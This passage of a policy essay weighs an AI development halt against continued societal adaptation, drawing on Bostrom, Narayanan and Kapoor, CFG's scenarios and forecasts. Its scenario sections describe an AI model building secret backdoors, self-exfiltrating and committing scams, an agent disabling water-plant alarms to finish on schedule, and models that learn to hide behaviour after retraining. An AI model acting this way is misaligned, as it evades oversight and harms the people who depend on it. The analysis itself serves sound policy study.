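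Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Building superintelligence immediately would then raise life expectancy unless its chance of killing everyone exceeded 97% (1 − 40/1400 ≈ 0.97). This is a break-even point and not a level of risk that he calls acceptable. He goes on to ask how long people should wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting is worthwhile for as long as another year of research saves more expected life than people lose by dying in the meantime. The best delay in years is

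*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe at the start and *r* is the continuous rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after superintelligence are *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1400. If the number in square brackets is below 1, the best delay is zero.

| Chance of catastrophe at the start | Research cuts it by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
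|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No delay | No delay | 1.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is usually pointless if safety research is very slow, and it soon becomes unnecessary if the research is very fast. In Bostrom's more elaborate models, which include the safety windfall, the best choice is often to pause for months or a few years once the system exists.

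The simple formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.76% of the world's population a year. With the lower rate, a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year would justify waiting nearly five years instead of none. The correction matters less for long delays, because the people alive today would die at a rising rate as they aged.

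Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now. Anyone who cares about future generations has a stronger reason to wait, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, one critic objected that the calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem, and predicted that people would quote it to support acceleration anyway. Bostrom answered that he was examining one part of ethics and would not endorse it as the whole.

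Waiting still carries risks when we take a wider view. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, written in 2021, weighed the danger of releasing superintelligence against the other dangers people face while they wait. Its author was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. Selfish decision-makers should rationally accept an even higher risk, which is a reason not to let them choose the timing.

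The economic loss from a halt depends on the period measured. Gan estimates what customers lose when a developer delays its models to limit risk. In one version of Gan's example, the cheapest policy starts with seven and a half months devoted to safety research. Customers then lose about 4% of the value of AI services over five years, but about half over the first two. A politician facing an election within two years would notice mainly the two-year loss, so support for a halt could collapse before its benefits appeared.

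### Halts that never end

People have long worried that a halt could become permanent. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists as a common objection the fear that people might never build powerful AI and "die when the Earth is eaten by the sun". Some supporters of a halt do want it to be permanent for certain kinds of AI, though MIRI's researchers do not.

Bostrom describes how a temporary halt could become permanent without anyone choosing it. Each time a restart date arrived, the danger would be immediate and the benefits distant, so officials could keep postponing, like a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Whoever is in charge, now or later, might also be healthy enough to prefer waiting. Competition would normally prevent such delays, so Bostrom worries more about a single dominant country or an international body with wide discretion.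 Strict worldwide enforcement makes a halt more effective, but it also removes the rivals who would otherwise force a decision.

Finke notes that even a treaty with no exit clause can legally end if all its members consent. A national ban can end by repeal, as Ukraine's nuclear moratorium did. AI would put much more money and military power at stake, so a halt seems more likely to end too early than to last forever.

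### Pause or slowdown

In September 2026, some writers argued that a slowdown would avoid the problem of when to restart. One proposal would spread a year of progress at the 2025 pace over five to ten years, and keep to that rate until superintelligence arrived. Workers would have time to retrain, students could better predict which jobs would exist when they graduated, and engineers could repair vulnerable systems. Companies might also find a slowdown easier to accept. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests that the frontier companies coordinate to slow their releases gradually, since a sudden stop has little appeal for them.

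Supporters of a pause reply that a slowdown only hides the question of whether development is safe, because regulators who cannot tell whether it is safe to restart cannot tell whether it is safe to continue slowly either. Regulators would also have to choose a speed and measure it, while a ban on large training runs is simpler to write and enforce. Under a steady slowdown, development would continue even if researchers understood none of the new models.

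In Gan's calculations, whether slowing down lowers the chance of catastrophe depends on what researchers learn. One way to slow down is to reserve most compute for customers and safety work, which lengthens the 18-month period in the example to 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, this raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because people spend longer with each dangerous model. In ten versions where the research helps, the same rule lowers the chance by 15 to 71 percentage points.

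Governments could also combine the two by allowing one limited increase in capability, then stopping until researchers understood the new models and institutions had adjusted. Finke's gradually rising cap could work this way. Each increase would need its own test, but a mistake would expose the world to a somewhat stronger model rather than a 56-fold jump.

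## Continued adaptation, and how likely each course is

AI development may never stop, because people might repair each kind of harm as it appears. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that people and organisations will stay in control of AI and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They oppose drastic measures against superintelligence because they think such measures would do serious damage if AI turned out to be normal.

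### Why the effects might come slowly

A better model changes little until someone builds products with it, people adopt them, and industries reorganise around them. Narayanan and Kapoor think each step can only happen so fast, especially where mistakes are dangerous. For example, the software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis prediction tool that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who already suspected sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious about the next tool.

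Reorganising work around a new technology can take decades. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and retrained their workers. Generative AI reached users faster. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used it, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

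If AI spreads this slowly, sudden mass unemployment is unlikely, and so is a moratorium in response to it. Job losses would come to one industry at a time, so unions, courts and regulators could deal with each in turn, and voters would rarely all be angry at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect misaligned systems to fail while the stakes are low. If a robot sent to buy paper clips "as quickly as possible" stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory. They treat deception, in which a system behaves well until it has power, as an engineering problem, and point out that better AI also helps people detect it. They class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032,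 until further measurements settled the question.

The comparison can also support precaution. If the measurements might have come too late to deflect the asteroid, governments would have had good reason to prepare a mission at 2%. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that people can control AI without aligning it, and that policymakers can give speculative risks a low priority.

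Neither a disappointing model nor an impressive one settles whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right. Interest in their essay rose after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, apparently because the model disappointed some people. On their website, AI as Normal Technology, they replied that anyone persuaded by the release might not have understood the thesis, which is about how technology and society change together.

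### How a society adapts

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. People can avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage afterwards. With voice-cloning fraud, for example, a law could punish anyone who clones a voice without consent, banks could confirm large payments through a second channel, and insurers could repay the victims. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which society assesses a risk, works out responses and puts them into practice, then starts again as the technology changes.

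Many of these defences work whether or not the attacker uses AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, so training a model to refuse will not stop much fraud, but email filters, safer browsers and staff training can. Computer security has come through similar shocks. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading search engines and shopping sites. Companies responded by patching faster, improving browsers and operating systems, and paying outsiders to report flaws. Programs called fuzzers, which bombard software with unusual inputs, have found flaws at a superhuman rate for years. Anyone can download them, but they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems best.

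Defenders need time to do all this. In 2025 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a leading developer's first demonstration of a capability and the point when it is cheap and widely available. Capabilities spread because later developers can reproduce them with less money and compute. Toner advises using the buffer to prepare, since nobody can contain the capability permanently.

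Narayanan and Kapoor developed their case against restrictions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted that AI would change employment slowly but thought its dangers justified extraordinary measures. Narayanan and Kapoor call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They cite encryption as a historical warning. The American government restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software, but the same technology later made online banking possible.

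This argument works better against restrictions meant to prevent misuse than against a halt prompted by misalignment. A company whose model helps a criminal is at most indirectly responsible. OpenAI was directly responsible when its own agents attacked Hugging Face, and the harm had already happened. A training ban that Congress passed after such an attack would also go through normal lawmaking, so by the argument's own test it would be less extraordinary than an emergency order.

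They also say that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, so containing it would require increasingly intrusive controls. MIRI's draft treaty depends on the opposite view, that governments can track advanced chips. Both could be right at different times, because chips are scarce now but better methods reduce the number a developer needs.

### Did the conditions hold in 2026?

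Adaptation works best if AI spreads slowly, people can reverse the harm, and defenders have enough time between one generation of models and the next. Evidence from 2026 supports the first condition for jobs, where mainly beginners have become worse off. Security is different because, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, an attacker can cause harm without first reorganising a company. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk.

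AI developers also adopt their own models much faster than hospitals adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks come mainly from deployment rather than development, but the Hugging Face attack began in a developer's own test. They could reply that giving an agent a route to the internet counts as deployment. Rules about deployment would then have to cover what companies do internally, which would make those rules more like the limits on development that Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid.

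Most of the known harm in 2026 was reversible. OpenAI contained its agents, and the disrupted American banks and airlines reopened. But nobody can take back the records stolen from Mexican agencies, or a model's weights once someone posts them online. Neither repairs nor compensation could undo a severe pandemic. So a society that adapted well to ordinary cyberattacks might still need to prevent some harms altogether.

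The failures in November show that defending against AI can also cause disruption. On 19 November, Zvi reported another weekly rise in cyber incidents, most of which came with assurances that there had been no attack. AI traffic had reportedly overloaded some systems, and hurried patching had crashed others. His summary is weak evidence of a trend because it gives no totals and organisations have reasons to deny an attack. If the explanations are true, they partly support the adaptation view, because defenders were fixing flaws before criminals could use them. They also suggest that AI finds flaws faster than old systems can be safely patched.

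Time looks like the weakest condition. Blank (2026) writes in *Anthropic Mythos* that security specialists had spent a decade preparing for a quantum computer able to break the encryption that protects most of the internet. American officials published new encryption standards before anyone had built such a machine. Defenders had no comparable warning of Anthropic's Mythos, and Blank thinks it shifted the advantage towards attackers. Members of a security network wanted much longer than a few months, and agreed in OODA Loop's *The OODA Network April 2026 Monthly Meeting* (2026) that the next 12 to 36 months would determine whether organisations could rebuild their systems fast enough to avoid widespread disruption.

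Suppose a dangerous capability becomes widely available six months after its first demonstration, and organisations need 12 to 36 months to build defences. They would be exposed for 6 to 30 months. If a new dangerous capability appeared every six months, they would also be working on two to six sets of defences at once. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting access can gain only a few months, so they favour putting the effort into defences. But a few extra months would be worth having because they would shorten the exposure, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limiting access may help in the short run.

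The buffer for the strongest models has lasted longer than a few months so far. Anthropic's Fable became public in June, and in mid-November Zvi wrote that nobody had yet released an open model of that class. Closed rivals were much closer, with Google's Gemini 4 Neon scoring four points below the newest Fable on the Artificial Analysis index. For misuse, the gap between closed and open models matters more than the gap between closed rivals, because companies can monitor users of their closed models and refuse some requests, which they cannot do once anyone can download the model.

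Adaptation also needs governments that can do ordinary things well, such as funding repairs at thousands of small utilities. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the American government's slow procedures for its poor record on such work, and say this makes quick action against a few AI companies more tempting. In early May, after Mythos found thousands of serious software flaws, the administration called in the heads of five companies. It proposed compulsory pre-release checks modelled on drug approval, according to the Center for Public Policy and Private Enterprise's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*. By September, President Trump was dismissing calls for guardrails.

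If companies come to rely on AI to defend against cyberattacks, they will have more reason to oppose a halt. In Tapestry Networks' *AI, Mythos, and the cybersecurity inflection point* (2026), company directors and executives described AI as both a new source of risk and an indispensable defence. A bank that counts on next year's model to find security flaws that this year's model missed will see a training ban as a threat to its security, unless it trusts that attackers will also be limited to old models.

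### What separates the two courses in CFG's scenarios

CFG's scenarios assign no probabilities, but they show which assumptions lead towards a halt.

| Scenario | Main assumptions | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Good training data and funding run short | Investment collapses, and people adapt to useful but limited AI | One late breakthrough spreads; after a wave of hacking, governments ban the publication of large models |
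| Big AI | Agents are useful but need supervision; a few American companies dominate | America bans open release of large models, and a European rival succeeds | The dominant companies suspend services in Europe during a dispute over regulation |
| Diplomacy | AI speeds up its own development, alignment lags, and an incident frightens governments | A treaty licenses developers and limits capability, and members raise the limit | America and China ban new public releases but continue in secret |
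| Arms race | Governments treat AI as a weapon, and nobody can verify what rivals are doing | War breaks out, and both sides strike data centres | A nuclear standoff leads both sides to pause some military projects |
| Take-off | AI automates research, and governments back their leading companies | AI brings abundance, and people later choose to slow down | AI systems seize control |

None of the ten endings has governments stopping all development of more capable AI for years. Several include a shorter or narrower stop, but the amount of harm does not explain which ones do. In "Diplomacy", a model called Nova builds secret entry points into its developer's systems while it is supposed to be improving their security. Months later, when a user presses it to make quick money, it copies itself to rented servers and raises about $140,000 through scams and thefts before the company and the American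 military shut it down. Nobody dies, but the President asks companies to pause deployment, and they resume work on new capabilities only after an international summit. In "Take-off", a virus attack kills people, but development continues.

The Nova incident has no human villain, so people blame the AI. It also happens while governments can still imagine doing without the next model. When the virus appears in "Take-off", companies already depend on AI, and each government regards its leading developer as a national asset. These differences fit the evidence on warning shots. However, CFG wrote the assumptions and the outcomes together, so the stories are not a test of whether the assumptions cause the outcomes.

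A government may also want a halt and not get one. In "Arms race", China offers to pause military AI in a deal tied to Taiwan, and the United States refuses because neither side could check the other's compliance. In "Diplomacy", the company EthosAI announces that it can no longer control the risks of its newest model. Its filters catch 95% of attempts to get around the safeguards, but one success could help terrorists build a biological weapon. EthosAI asks the American and Chinese governments to ban models above a certain level of ability, including those used only inside companies. The two governments ban releases instead, because neither will give up its own research.

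In the ending called "Unstable pause", this compromise works badly. Outside researchers cannot study the strongest models, so safety research falls behind, and the public cannot adapt to systems it never sees. In 2031 the leading American company persuades a new president to permit a twelve-month trial of its research agents in secure government facilities, and China follows within days. A ban on release can therefore block adaptation without stopping development. Real governments might choose such a ban, as the fictional ones do, because it is easier to check and requires them to give up less.

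### One infrastructure failure, two courses

Suppose an AI agent is installing security updates for several water companies in March 2028. To finish on schedule, it disables alarms at treatment plants in six cities. Four million people have no safe tap water for ten days, and 150 die. Investigators soon establish what the agent did.

In the first course, testers find the same behaviour in every leading company's models, retraining only teaches the models to hide it, and the United States and China already have inspectors who can check each other's data centres. In the second course, testers find the behaviour in one company's model, and requiring an engineer to approve each update prevents a repeat.

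| | Forced halt | Continued adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Public response | Anger grows as more models fail the tests, and most people blame AI in general | Most people blame one developer and the water companies, and attention fades by summer |
| Law | Congress bans training above a compute limit, and a treaty with China follows | Congress requires manual controls, incident reports and insurance |
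| Developers | They sell existing models and cut spending on new ones | They pay compensation, add monitoring and release new models within months |
| Research | Safety researchers study existing models; some developers look for cheaper methods in secret | Capability research continues, and safety researchers try to keep up with each new model |
| Five years later | Public models are little better than in 2028, unused chips have piled up, and governments disagree about restarting | Much stronger models run more of the water system, which fails less often but is harder to operate by hand |

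The same deaths occur in both courses. The courses differ in whether a cheap repair works and whether governments can enforce a ban. Officials could find out both before any disaster by testing models from several companies and setting up inspections. One course can also turn into the other. A second failure that got past the engineers could lead to a ban in 2030. If a halt collapsed after two years, the water companies would face stronger models without having practised on the ones in between.

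People would have to adapt even during a halt. According to the summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he thinks AI frozen at its July 2026 level would still transform society over 20 years as much as the internet did. The water companies would keep their existing AI agents, so they would need manual controls whichever course is taken. Many of the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early warning systems, would also help whatever happens. Their support for open models is harder to combine with a halt. They favour spreading powerful AI widely as a defence against concentrated power, but accept that this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

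### Estimates of how likely a halt is

Cappelen and colleagues consider whether humanity will survive AI over the next few thousand years. They say humanity fails to survive if it goes extinct, if its population suffers a drastic and lasting fall, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. In their model, humanity gets four chances: powerful AI proves scientifically too hard to build, a worldwide ban works, powerful AI systems have goals that leave people unharmed, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. They estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have failed.

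Cappelen and colleagues try several sets of numbers to show how the result depends on them. The table adds the chance that the science succeeds and a ban then works, calculated from their first two figures.

| Imagined reader | Science proves too hard | A ban works if it does not | Science succeeds and a ban works | Humanity does not survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 9% | 0.01% |
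| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 18% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 28.5% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 9% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist both give a 9% chance to a future in which a ban is needed and works. The optimist sees a 10% chance that a ban will be needed and a 90% chance that it would then work, and the pessimist reverses these figures. Readers therefore can't infer much about how dangerous someone thinks AI is from their estimate of the chance of a halt alone. The model can also be used to estimate how much a ban reduces risk. If the moderate optimist gave a ban no chance of working, the risk that humanity does not survive would double to 12.5%.

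Cappelen and colleagues find the strong optimist's numbers unreasonable and conclude that the overall risk is significant, say at least 5%. They do not offer any of these columns as a forecast of a ban. They require a ban to last thousands of years, so a worldwide moratorium of 20 years would not count by itself.

The AI Futures Project's estimate covers a much shorter period. Rodriguez and Cox report that the project gives a 5–20% chance to Plan A or something like it, in which the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown and superintelligence arrives around 2040. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if that happens. Together, the two estimates imply about a 4–17% chance that such a deal happens and avoids catastrophe.

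Plan A would hardly feel like a halt to people living through it. In its scenario, the American and Chinese economies grow by about 85% by 2032–33, and countries then limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and payments from the proceeds of AI support the rest. AI development pauses in the mid-2030s at the level of the best human experts, and the pause can last indefinitely if nobody solves alignment. This future could reasonably count as a slowdown, a long pause or a very fast form of adaptation.

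Combining these figures or subtracting them from 100% does not give the chance of continued adaptation. If Plan A has a 10% chance, the other 90% includes adaptation, but also a ban by another route, a technical plateau, a war over data centres and AI systems taking control. The estimates also cover different lengths of time, and differ in whether they assume that the science succeeds and whether they count a slowdown.

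Loose definitions can make a confident forecast uninformative. Narayanan and Kapoor cite forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus who gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The question defined parity by performance in mathematics, physics and computer science exams, which is a poor guide to whether AI could replace professional workers. A useful question about a halt would name the country, the threshold, the shortest stop that counts and a closing date, such as "Will the United States prohibit all training runs above 10²⁶ operations for at least 12 consecutive months before 2031?"

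Narayanan and Kapoor reject all numerical estimates of AI risk. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but AI catastrophe has no similar record or precise model, so experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason not to base a law on the difference between 5% and 10%, but people still have to judge likelihood. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe slow, manageable change as the median outcome, which implies that they think more disruptive outcomes have a substantial chance.

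### Short pauses within continued growth

A halt and adaptation can also happen together, as they do on stock exchanges. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which briefly stop trading when prices move too sharply. These pauses have not reduced the market's long-term growth. OpenAI's stops in 2026 were also brief.

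This mixed course looks more likely over the next few years than a long worldwide halt or uninterrupted growth. It needs no treaty, companies have already done it, and their models still misbehave often enough to give them reason to do it again. For example, one country might suspend training while others continue, or regulators might require a wait before each new model helps build the next. Kokotajlo expects that developing superintelligence safely would require developers to stop and reassess several times, and perhaps to restart some training runs with a different design.

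Forecasters could be right both to call a pause almost certain and to expect AI to advance nearly as fast as before, if pauses are short. Suppose that each year brings a 30% chance of a three-month pause across the whole field. The chance of at least one pause within ten years is about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97), but developers would spend an average of only nine months of the decade paused.

The length of the pauses will show whether adaptation is still working. If repairs keep working, developers should be able to restart about as quickly as OpenAI did. If each pause lasts longer than the last because old repairs have stopped working, companies could end up in a long halt that nobody planned. Short pauses could also prevent a longer one, because each successful restart gives officials a reason to believe that companies can manage the danger themselves.
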